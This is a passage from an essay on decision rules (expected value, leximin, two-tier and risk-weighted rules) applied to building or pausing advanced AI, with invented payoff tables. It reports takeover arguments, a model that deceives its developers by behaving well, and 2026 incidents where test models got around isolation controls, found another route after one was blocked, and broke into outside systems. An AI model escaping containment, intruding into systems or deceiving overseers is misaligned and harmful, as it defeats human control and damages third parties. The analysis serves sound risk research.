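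Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all as answers to money-pump arguments. On the simplest version, people keep to the plan even though, all things considered, they would now prefer to drop it. He thinks choosing against one's own preference in this way is irrational. They adopted the plan to get something they wanted, and once they hold B, keeping to it no longer gets them what they want.

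A chooser could instead change their preferences to fit the plan, so that they no longer want to swap B for A. This avoids the fee, but having to abandon their original preferences to escape exploitation supports the critics' case against those preferences. Or the chooser could make it impossible to deviate from the plan, as Odysseus did by having himself tied to the mast. Gustafsson replies that the original problem doesn't include this option. A civilization might have such an option, perhaps a treaty that is very hard to leave, but using it could leave the civilization worse off than paying the exploiter's fee.

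A subtler version says that people can care about keeping to their plans, so that "A after breaking my plan" is a worse outcome than plain A. Gustafsson thinks it irrational to care about this for its own sake. Elga similarly finds a bare rule against breaking plans no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors. His example is Sally, who cares only about money. Her possible gains and losses from Bet B are the same whether she has already refused Bet A or was only ever offered Bet B, so Elga sees no reason why an earlier plan should require her to accept Bet B in one case but not the other.

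Zhao replies that past commitments sometimes do matter. A promise, for example, gives a person a reason to do something they would otherwise have no reason to do. But breaking a promise usually lets somebody else down, and it is less clear whom Sally lets down by changing her mind. Rabinowicz takes a middle position in the 2000 paper, holding that a resolute person can't be exploited but that rationality doesn't require anyone to be resolute.

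### Using resolute choice for one purpose only

Zhao uses resolute choice to extend the long-run argument to single choices. Defenders of leximin who rely on resolute choice to avoid money pumps have to explain why they don't also have to accept Zhao's conclusion.

| Attitude to plans | Zhao's extension to single choices | Pumps against violations of Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the best plan | Succeeds, if its other conditions hold | Fail |
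| Judge each choice by what can still happen | Fails | Succeed |

A critic who accepts Zhao's extension can't also argue that worst-case choosers will be money-pumped, since those choosers may be resolute too. Gustafsson can use money-pump arguments against them because he rejects resolute choice, but he then needs an argument other than Zhao's to show that expected value applies to a single choice.

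A defender of leximin can be resolute about all their choices without contradiction in two cases. In the first, they would use a worst-case rule for a whole lifetime of choices. Zhao's argument doesn't apply to them because it starts from a preference for expected value over the long run, which they lack. In the second, they face a choice whose stakes exceed those of all their other choices combined, a case that Zhao excludes. Their best plan might be to follow expected value in ordinary matters and a worst-case rule in that one. But the size of the stakes then justifies the exception, and an unrepeatable choice need not have large stakes.

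The defender could also try to separate the two uses. In a pump, the chooser knows every possible offer in advance and makes a definite plan, whereas hardly anyone has a plan for all the gambles of a lifetime, most of which they can't foresee. It seems reasonable to hold people to plans they have made but not to plans they would have made. This distinction may be enough to resist Zhao, but it doesn't answer Gustafsson, whose objections apply even to a short plan made five minutes ago.

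Without a distinction of this kind, the defender can't treat this choice as separate from all others when Zhao appeals to a lifetime policy and then treat it as part of a binding plan when an exploiter appears. Followers of stochastic leximin and the two-tier rule avoid this problem because they can reject resolute choice and still be safe from the pumps that exploit violations of Independence.

### One act or a plan

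How these arguments apply depends on whether the decision is a single act or a plan that someone can change later. If it is a single act, nobody can money-pump the chooser and resolute choice is irrelevant, so the case against the rule has to rest directly on Independence or Continuity. If the plan can be changed later, it matters whether the chooser applies the rule once to the whole plan or again at each decision point.

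The difference can be large. As a single act, the earlier coin toss between a sure 50 and a gamble with a 2% risk of ending at 0 satisfies a 1% limit on risk and has an expected value of 74. Suppose the chooser can review the result and switch to a sure 50. If the toss leads to the gamble, they will switch because its 2% risk exceeds the limit, so the toss is worth only 50. Someone who foresees this would give up almost 24 in expected value to abolish the review. The two-tier rule favours the sure 50 with or without the review.

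People often make the mistake of describing the decision inconsistently within an argument. They call it a single, final choice when someone mentions the long run or a money pump, but when asked about the dangers of the option they favour, they say it can always be stopped later.

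## Whether decisions about advanced AI are made only once

Calling a decision about AI "one-shot" can mean any of four things:

- *It will not recur.* Nobody will face a choice like it again.
- *It is irreversible.* Nobody can undo the result.
- *It allows no learning.* Nobody can use a failure to do better next time.
- *Its stakes swamp all others.* The possible loss exceeds anything the chooser's other decisions could gain.

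People often assert all four together, but each can be true without the others. The extinction of a species is irreversible, but many species have gone extinct and conservationists learn from those losses. An emergency doctor who never hears what happened to her patients makes similar choices every day but learns nothing from her mistakes.

Decisions about AI also differ in these respects. In the table, a model's *weights* are the numbers that make up the trained system, and anyone who has them can run a copy.

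| Decision | Does it recur? | Can people undo it? | Can they learn from failure? | Do its stakes swamp all others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a training run by six weeks | Yes | Partly, since the run can go ahead later | Yes | No |
| Offer a model through the developer's own servers | Yes | Yes, by withdrawing it | Yes | Not so far |
| Publish a model's weights | Yes | No | Yes | Not so far |
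| Run a system that could seize permanent control, if its goals turn out wrong | No | No | No | Yes |

Only the last decision is one-shot in every sense. People disagree about whether anyone will face it, how likely it is to go wrong, and whether it would be recognized at the time.

### The first critical try

Bostrom, who proposed the maxipok rule, has long argued that trial and error can't work against existential risks, because after one error nobody could try again. He thinks a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than people, could present such a risk. An unfriendly one would stop people from replacing it or changing its preferences, so humanity would get one chance to build it well.

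Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, develops this into an argument about *alignment*, which roughly means getting an AI system to do what its makers intend. He accepts that developers can learn a lot from weak systems, whose mistakes people survive. But he argues that at some point they will, for the first time, run a system capable enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. He calls this the "first critical try", and if it fails, nobody can learn from it. He thinks that with unlimited retries, researchers would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed.

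Yudkowsky argues that lessons from weaker systems may not carry over to stronger ones. Developers have to train a system while its mistakes are survivable, then rely on its good behaviour lasting once they no longer are. Some problems may appear only in highly capable systems, or come back after a first fix. His example is a system that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. If this deception arises about midway through the sequence of alignment problems, around half of the problems will first appear after it, when good behaviour has become poor evidence of good goals.

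Researchers could try to provoke the later problems early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky agrees this would help, but only if they foresee the right problems, reproduce them, and find solutions that still work on the more dangerous system. He doubts they will do all of this for every problem that could be fatal.

He also thinks that a cautious developer can't avoid the critical try by building only weak systems, because others will build strong ones. He estimates that five more developers will be able to destroy the world two years after the leading one can. Yudkowsky and Soares call the default outcome "lethal" when introducing their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but add that people can still prevent anyone from creating superintelligence.

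None of this requires a worst-case rule. Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that he would accept a powerful AI able to carry out some pivotal task if its chance of killing more than a billion people were below 50%. His reason is that he believes the present course will almost certainly kill everyone. Both a follower of the two-tier rule and someone who maximizes expected value could agree with him. The first-critical-try argument is mainly a reason to think that failure is likely, and if failure is likely enough, almost any safer future already has a higher expected value.

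### What smaller failures can teach

In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but thought they could learn a great deal from experiments and failures before it. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a later response to the book, draws on work by Christiano and Joe Carlsmith. It accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's view that the probability is above 98%. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also considers the book's case unproven.

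So both sides can accept that the last try cannot be repeated. They disagree about how much people will learn from the earlier ones, and events in 2026 provide some evidence on that question.

In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, models at OpenAI got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes this as a "warning shot". OpenAI paused some training and strengthened its isolation and monitoring of models. In late August, its largest planned run of one type of training was still on hold.

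In response to OpenAI's disclosure, another developer, Anthropic, reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

These are the sort of failures we would expect if Christiano is right. People survived them, studied them and changed their practices. OpenAI found that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software surrounding its public product could reduce a model's tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. At Anthropic, the newest of the three models stopped when it concluded that its target was real, while the oldest recognized this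 and carried on. Anthropic warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

Other details fit Yudkowsky's view better. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the behaviour in late May, and according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. In early July the company's security staff blocked one route and rebuilt the affected system without understanding the wider problem. Within days the models had regained internet access by another route. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, but the company learned nothing from it until someone looked in July. OpenAI expects that future incidents may not resemble this one.

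What people learn can also be bad news. In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes that AI systems have already lied to people in pursuit of goals and hacked the criteria used to evaluate them, as Yudkowsky had warned. Aaronson thinks this should move any empirically minded person towards Yudkowsky's position.

Everyone's survival so far is very weak evidence about the critical try. If these models were too weak to kill everyone, people would have survived whether or not the methods used to align them would work on a superintelligence. The useful evidence is how the models behaved, how long people took to notice problems, and whether the fixes lasted.

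### Many choices by many people

The decisions that lead up to the critical try recur. Developers decide for each new model whether to train it, how to test it and when to release it, and other people keep reconsidering those decisions.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers want the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They say that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). OpenAI endorsed the statement and placed the need to slow down "at some point in the future" (also quoted in Mowshowitz). The signers and OpenAI both assume that later decisions about the pace of AI will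 still be possible.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), thinks the risk from building AI depends on many choices, such as how carefully developers train a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He opposes a pause but wants development to slow down.

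Anthropic has taken some steps of this kind. It delayed the first main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay. He also proposes a law requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day version.

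A wait between models gives people time to discover a failure in one before it can affect the next. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much time these measures would buy, using a model built by the forecasting group AI Futures Project:

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
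| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research |
| 60–90-day wait, applied to every improvement | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research |

The six-week delay achieves so little partly because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland supports the waits but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, probably with international agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts, but doesn't really argue, that careful work and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable.

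US export controls led to the suspension of some Anthropic models, which later returned, so at least one large decision about AI proved easy to undo. After the summer's incidents, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged developers to slow down together, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that European Union investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could begin as early as December.

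This is a series of decisions, but unlike in the colleague's hundred coin tosses, no single decision-maker controls it, and one company's caution doesn't bind the others. The employees who signed the July statement say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI did pause some of its own training after the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the world may have to pace AI development. There was no agreed way to do that when the breach and the pause happened.

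### One fatal step among many

Spreading risk over many decisions can make each one look less alarming without reducing the total risk. Suppose developers will build ten more generations of models. Exactly one will be the critical try, nobody knows which, and it has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. If each generation is equally likely to be the critical one, each carries a 1% risk, and the total risk is still 10%.

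Learning lowers the overall risk. If each generation teaches developers enough to cut by a fifth the chance that the critical try would fail, the overall risk is about 4.5%. The risk is about 1.3% if the critical try comes last, but still 10% if it comes first, because developers have had no time to learn. If the lessons don't carry over to more dangerous systems, the risk is 10% wherever the critical try comes.

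Christiano and Yudkowsky could both accept this arithmetic. They would disagree about how large a reduction each generation brings, and whether the reductions continue once systems can deceive their developers. Having a series of choices helps only to the extent that earlier choices improve later ones.

There may also be no single critical try. People could hand over more and more of the economy to AI systems because the systems are useful, until they could no longer take it back. Each step might be reversible when they took it, even though the whole sequence was not. A safety rule applied to each step separately could then approve them all, as with the hundred small risks.

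### Several companies with the same flaw

The risks at different companies may also be connected. Suppose five companies each have a 2% chance of losing control of a dangerous system. How much a shared flaw matters depends on whether one failure is enough for a catastrophe or the other companies' systems could contain it:

| | Independent risks | One flaw shared by all five |
|---|---|---|
| One failure causes a catastrophe | 9.6% | 2% |
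| Catastrophe occurs only if all five fail | About 3 in a billion | 2% |

If one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, independence raises the risk because there are five separate chances of failure. In Samuelson's bets, by contrast, independent results protect the bettor. If the companies can protect one another, independence greatly reduces the risk, but a shared flaw removes nearly all of that protection. Amodei's hope that well-built AI will help defend people against carelessly built AI therefore depends on the well-built systems not having the same flaw.

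The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic appear to share some causes. Both companies tested powerful models without all the safeguards that protect their public products, and both relied on isolation that didn't work. But OpenAI's models exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities, while Anthropic's used an internet connection that the company and its testing partner had left open by mistake. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Competitive pressure may be another shared cause, since it could lead every company to skip the same precautions.

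One advantage of shared flaws is that a company can learn from another's failure. Anthropic found its three incidents because OpenAI had disclosed its own. This works only if the first failure is survivable and the company that suffers it tells the others.

### Which claim needs the evidence

The argument from a single choice depends on the claim that the stakes far outweigh those of all other choices, because the long-run argument for expected value can cover a unique choice with ordinary stakes. Irreversibility matters mainly because it can make the stakes that large. Having no chance to learn makes failure more likely and waiting less useful, but an expected-value calculation can include both effects. The argument doesn't need the claim that the choice won't recur, which is false for most decisions about AI.

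To support the claim about stakes, one must show that an AI system could kill everyone or take control permanently, and that the decision under discussion could lead to this. The incidents of 2026 support part of that case by showing that AI agents can get around technical controls and do serious things nobody told them to do. They don't show that the result could be permanent, since OpenAI stopped its agents once it noticed them. The case for permanence still depends on reasoning, such as Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's, about much more capable systems. That reasoning is strong enough to take seriously, and even some critics of Yudkowsky's confidence accept that a takeover is plausible. But the reasoning applies far more directly to a decision to run such a system than to a decision about whether to delay one training run by six weeks.

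The most common mistake is to offer evidence for one of the four claims and draw a conclusion that depends on another. For example, the fact that nobody has ever built a superintelligence shows that the situation is new, but people recover from many new situations. Critics make a similar mistake when they cite incidents people have survived as proof that no later incident could be final.

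## Building or pausing AI under each rule, with numbers

Suppose a civilization must either build a very powerful AI system or pause, and can never revisit the decision. The figures below are invented and serve only to show how the rules differ:

| | Extinction (worth 0) | Lasting misrule or stagnation (20) | A world like today's (60) | A very good future (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 5% | 5% | 10% | 80% |
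| Pause | 3% | 12% | 75% | 10% |

Pausing is safer here, but someone might build the system anyway, and wars and pandemics would still be possible. Pausing usually preserves a world like today's, though it is also more likely than building to end in misrule or stagnation.

### What each rule recommends

Build has an expected value of (0.05 × 20) + (0.1 × 60) + (0.8 × 100) = 87, and Pause has 57.4. The risk-weighted rule with r(p) = p², which squares the chance of each improvement, gives Build (0.95² × 20) + (0.9² × 40) + (0.8² × 40) = 76.05.

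| Rule | Build | Pause | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 87 | 57.4 | Build |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | 76.05 | 48.12 | Build |
| Maximin (worst outcome) | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| Possibility leximin (list of outcomes) | 0, 20, 60, 100 | 0, 20, 60, 100 | Tie |
| Easwaran's rule, logarithmic weights | 216 | 150 | Build |
| Stochastic leximin (chance of extinction) | 5% | 3% | Pause |
| Two-tier rule, extinction as the catastrophe | 5% | 3% | Pause |

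As in Buchak's climate model, the worst-case rules disagree. Maximin and possibility leximin favour neither option, because either could end in any of the four outcomes. The worst outcomes also tie under Easwaran's rule, which then favours Build because of its better prospects. With the steeper tangent weights, it still favours Build, by 630 to 597.

Changing one probability from one in a trillion to zero is also enough to break possibility leximin's tie. If pausing could not lead to misrule, Pause's second-worst outcome would be 60 instead of 20, and the rule would choose Pause. If pausing could not lead to a very good future, the rule would choose Build because Build would have the longer list of outcomes.

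Ordinary risk aversion doesn't favor Pause. With r(p) = p^2.5, close to the most caution that Buchak considers reasonable, Build still scores about 71 to Pause's 45. Pause scores higher only if the exponent exceeds 20.

### How bad extinction would have to be

The expected-value result depends heavily on giving extinction a value of 0. With these values, someone in a world worth 60 would accept up to a 40% risk of extinction for a chance at a very good future worth 100, since 0.6 × 100 = 60, and many people would call that reckless.

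They can fix this without a worst-case rule by giving extinction a lower value. If extinction is worth −x, Build is worth 87 − 0.05x and Pause is worth 57.4 − 0.03x. These are equal when 0.02x = 29.6, so expected value favours Pause once x is more than 1,480. At x = 1,480, they would risk a world worth 60 for one worth 100 only if the chance of extinction were below about 2.5%, which is cautious but hardly extreme. Someone who also uses r(p) = p² would prefer Pause once x is more than about 727.

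So a finite weight can support the same choice as stochastic leximin and the two-tier rule. They differ in what happens as the safety advantage of Pause shrinks. Suppose we keep Build as it is and raise the extinction risk under Pause, taking the probability from the world like today's:

| Extinction risk under Pause, compared with Build | How far below zero extinction must be for expected value to favour Pause | Choice under stochastic leximin |
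|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points lower | 1,480 | Pause |
| 0.1 percentage points lower | About 30,700 | Pause |
| One in a million lower | About 31 million | Pause |
| One in a billion lower | About 31 billion | Pause |
| One in a billion higher | Build wins however bad extinction is | Build |

The extinction risk changes by only two in a billion between the last two rows, yet following stochastic leximin means giving up about 30 points of expected value for safety in the first of them and nothing in the second. The two-tier rule also switches between these rows.

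### Comparing that margin with published estimates

Nobody can estimate the risk from AI to within one in a billion. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) analyzes the answers of 1,321 AI researchers to a 2023 survey question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. That range is 700 million times as wide as one in a billion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025), which reports the survey, found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded.

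Individual researchers disagree just as much. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as putting the chance of extinction at about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. In an older project, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptical forecasters gave a 0.12% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the concerned experts gave 20%.

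A chooser who asks AI systems instead will find much more agreement. Kauk put the survey question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. But Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including published surveys, so their agreement doesn't make the estimate more reliable.

These figures describe the overall danger, whereas stochastic leximin depends on the *difference* between building and pausing. The nearest recent evidence is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which asked experts in May and June to estimate the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's people by 2100. The median was 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if rapidly. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because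 it gives society less time to adapt. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

This is some reason to think that pausing would be safer, though nobody knows by how much. It isn't decisive, because it concerns slow progress rather than a pause, and a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity rather than extinction. Stochastic leximin also counts extinction from every cause, and in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert attributed only about 30% of all global catastrophic risk to AI if progress is slow. If advanced AI reduced extinction risk from other sources by even slightly more than it added, the rule would favour Build.

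Disagreement about whether pausing raises or lowers extinction risk is enough to make the rule unstable. Suppose one adviser thinks pausing would lower the risk from 5% to 3%, and another thinks it would raise it to 6%, perhaps because less careful developers would catch up. A chooser who takes a weighted average of their estimates will pause if the first adviser gets slightly more than a third of the weight, and build if that adviser gets slightly less. Such a small shift in weight hardly changes the expected value of either option.

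Large differences in the estimates can change which option expected value favours. If Build's extinction risk rose above about 37%, the probabilities of its other outcomes fell in proportion, and Pause stayed the same, expected value would favour Pause even with extinction valued at 0. Someone who shares Irving's estimate and thinks a pause would remove most of the risk therefore doesn't need a worst-case rule to favour Pause.

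### What counts as a catastrophe

The two-tier rule's recommendation also depends on which outcomes the chooser counts as catastrophes. The researchers' survey combined extinction with permanent disempowerment, and Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe is broader than extinction. If misrule or stagnation counts as a catastrophe in the invented table, the chance of catastrophe is 10% under Build and 15% under Pause, so the two-tier rule favours Build.

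Some definitions of "catastrophic" include harms far smaller than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years under business as usual. The examples of such outcomes were more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. These probabilities therefore aren't estimates of extinction risk, and a two-tier rule with that threshold would put a very expensive accident in the same tier as the end of humanity.

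### An outcome worse than extinction

So far, extinction has been the worst possible outcome in this example. We now add a worse one, a future of lasting, widespread suffering, worth −50. Its probability is one in a million under Build and two in a million under Pause, and we lower the probability of a world like today's by the same amount.

The expected values fall by about 0.0001 for Build and 0.0002 for Pause. But stochastic leximin now ranks Build above Pause, because Build is less likely to lead to the suffering future, which is the new worst outcome. The 2-point difference in extinction risk no longer affects the ranking, since extinction is now second worst. Because certain extinction carries no risk of the suffering future, stochastic leximin ranks it above both Build and Pause.

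| Rule | Build or Pause? | Is certain extinction better than both? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Build | No |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | Build | No |
| Maximin | Tie | Yes |
| Possibility leximin | Tie | Yes |
| Easwaran's rule | Build | Yes |
| Stochastic leximin | Build | Yes |
| Two-tier rule, only outcomes worse than extinction as the catastrophe | Build | Yes |
| Two-tier rule, extinction or worse as the catastrophe | Pause | No |

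Every rule that puts the worst outcome first would require giving up humanity and an 80% chance of a very good future to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of the new outcome. This would be true even if that outcome's value were only −0.01.

Expected value can also favour extinction, but only if the suffering future is bad enough to outweigh everything else. In this example, its value would have to be below about −87 million, or below about −38 million with r(p) = p². Someone who thinks a suffering future could be that bad should take the possibility seriously, but because of how bad they judge that future to be.

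The two-tier rule avoids this problem if its first tier covers extinction and anything worse. It then minimizes the combined probability of those outcomes, which is about 3% under Pause and 5% under Build. But the first tier does not distinguish extinction from a future of suffering. A chooser following the rule would accept turning the whole 3% risk of extinction into a risk of lasting suffering, as long as the total risk fell by one in a billion.

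### Pettigrew's argument about hastening extinction

Moderate risk aversion can favour extinction, as more extreme rules can. Pettigrew (2022) argues this in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, which targets *longtermism*, the view that our most urgent priority is to ensure a long and good future for humanity. He imagines a donor who can do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund that reduces the risk of extinction, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that works towards a painless end to humanity.

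Pettigrew measures value in years of extraordinarily happy life, and assumes that the most intense suffering is as bad as the greatest happiness is good. If the donor does nothing, the prospects are:

| Outcome | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long happy future | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Mediocre or shorter happy future | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long miserable future | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

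The Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the other charity raises it by the same amount. (The text gives the change as 1 in 10,000, but the formulas use 1 in 100,000.) The other probabilities change in proportion, so the Happy Future Fund makes the miserable future slightly more likely as well as the happy one. In an earlier version of the argument, *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Pettigrew (2022) explains that efforts to secure a long happy future may make the future long without making it happy.

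In expected value, the Happy Future Fund adds about a billion happy years. But suppose the donor uses r(p) = p^1.5, which values a 50% chance of 100 at about 35. The happy future's probability of 1 in 100,000 then gets a weight of about 1 in 32 million, while the miserable future's probability of 1 in 10 million gets about 1 in 6.7 million. Although the happy future is a hundred times as likely, it gets only about a fifth of the weight. Making both futures more likely is therefore a loss for this donor, who ranks the Quiet End Foundation first and the Happy Future Fund last.

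The same risk function doesn't favour extinction in the invented AI table, where it gives Build about 81, Pause about 52 and certain extinction 0. Pettigrew's result depends on a very unlikely best outcome and a worst outcome that is equally extreme, whereas in the table a very good future is likely.

#### Choosing for everyone else

Pettigrew also argues that donors who aren't risk-averse should choose as if they were. In his example, a leader roped to a group of climbers must decide, without consulting them, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch or turn back. Five of the eight would go on and three would rather turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because a decision that could harm people should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, so he concludes that donors should be cautious on their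 behalf.

Under Buchak's stronger principle, we should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk. Pettigrew thinks this goes too far if there is only a one-in-a-million chance that the person would object to the risk.

One objection is that such choices can override what everyone affected prefers. Pettigrew gives the example of Ann, who is neutral about risk, and Bob, who is slightly averse to it. Under option A, Ann gains 12 or loses 8 on a coin toss and Bob gets 0. Under option B, Bob faces the toss and Ann gets 1. Both prefer A, but their total is 1 higher under B however the coin lands. Pettigrew replies that any plausible theory based on the total, including the longtermist's own, implies choosing B, so the problem is not specific to risk aversion.

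#### How far the result depends on the numbers

Pettigrew finds that the result holds for any initial probability of extinction but is more sensitive to the value of the happy future. With r(p) = p^1.5, the Happy Future Fund wins if art, science and other achievements make that future more than about 2.5 times as valuable without making the miserable one worse. With r(p) = p^1.6, even multiplying the value by eight isn't enough. The Fund can also win if both charities spend part of the money on improving whatever future occurs. Pettigrew is agnostic about the overall conclusion and hopes the paper won't change where anyone donates.

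### Replies to Pettigrew

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) give the most practical reply in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*. If we fear a miserable future, we can try to prevent it directly, for example by working against permanent totalitarianism. Any given reduction in the chance of misery is better achieved by making happy or middling futures more likely than by making extinction more likely, whatever our attitude to risk.

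Trying to hasten extinction might also make misery more likely. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that humanity would die out voluntarily, so realistic methods would include war, weapons or rushing to build dangerous AI. Such an AI might disempower people without killing them. A risk-averse person therefore can't treat building AI recklessly as a reliable way to avoid a bad future.

They also reject giving extra weight to other people's caution. They suggest that the leader of the climbers should turn back because the others haven't consented to a serious risk of harm. Consent also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a consenting patient, even without knowing how cautious the patient is.

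Our choices also affect who will exist and what attitudes to risk they will have, which creates a further problem. Suppose a couple could have a child now who would grow up cautious and have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life. If they waited, they would have a different child, who would grow up to love risk and would certainly have a satisfactory life. The cautious child's attitude favours waiting, while the risk-loving child's favours having a child now. If the parents judge by the attitude of whichever child they have, they should have had the other. A civilization that tries to adopt its descendants' attitudes could face the same problem.

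These replies don't make risk-weighted theories favor delay. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe two planets that have a 70% chance of both becoming utopias and otherwise both become dystopias. A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and an extinct planet 0. With r(p) = p², letting both continue is worth −4, so extinction on both would be better. Humanity can end itself now, or wait for a technology with an even chance of letting it end civilization on the other planet too. Ending now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5, even though only waiting could prevent the gamble on the second planet.

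Waiting adds a middling outcome, extinction on both planets, which takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst. So the argument that a pause gives humanity time to gain new abilities may not always support pausing under a risk-averse rule.

### Rerunning the table

One can test a recommendation about AI by splitting the worst outcome or adding a worse one, then rerunning the table to see whether the recommendation changes. For example, extinction could be painless, worth 0, or drawn out, worth −1. Say the 5% extinction risk under Build is 4% painless and 1% drawn out, while the 3% risk under Pause is 1% painless and 2% drawn out. Stochastic leximin then switches from Pause to Build, although Build is still more likely to end in extinction and neither expected value changes by more than 0.02. A two-tier rule that counts both kinds of extinction as the catastrophe still favours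 Pause.

If such a small change reverses the verdict, the verdict depends more on how someone listed the outcomes than on the danger of AI. This problem often arises when a writer changes the definition of the worst case partway through an argument. The writer may cite survey figures for "extinction or disempowerment" to show how large the danger is, then count only extinction when comparing building with pausing. In the invented table, that change alone switches the two-tier rule's recommendation from Build to Pause.
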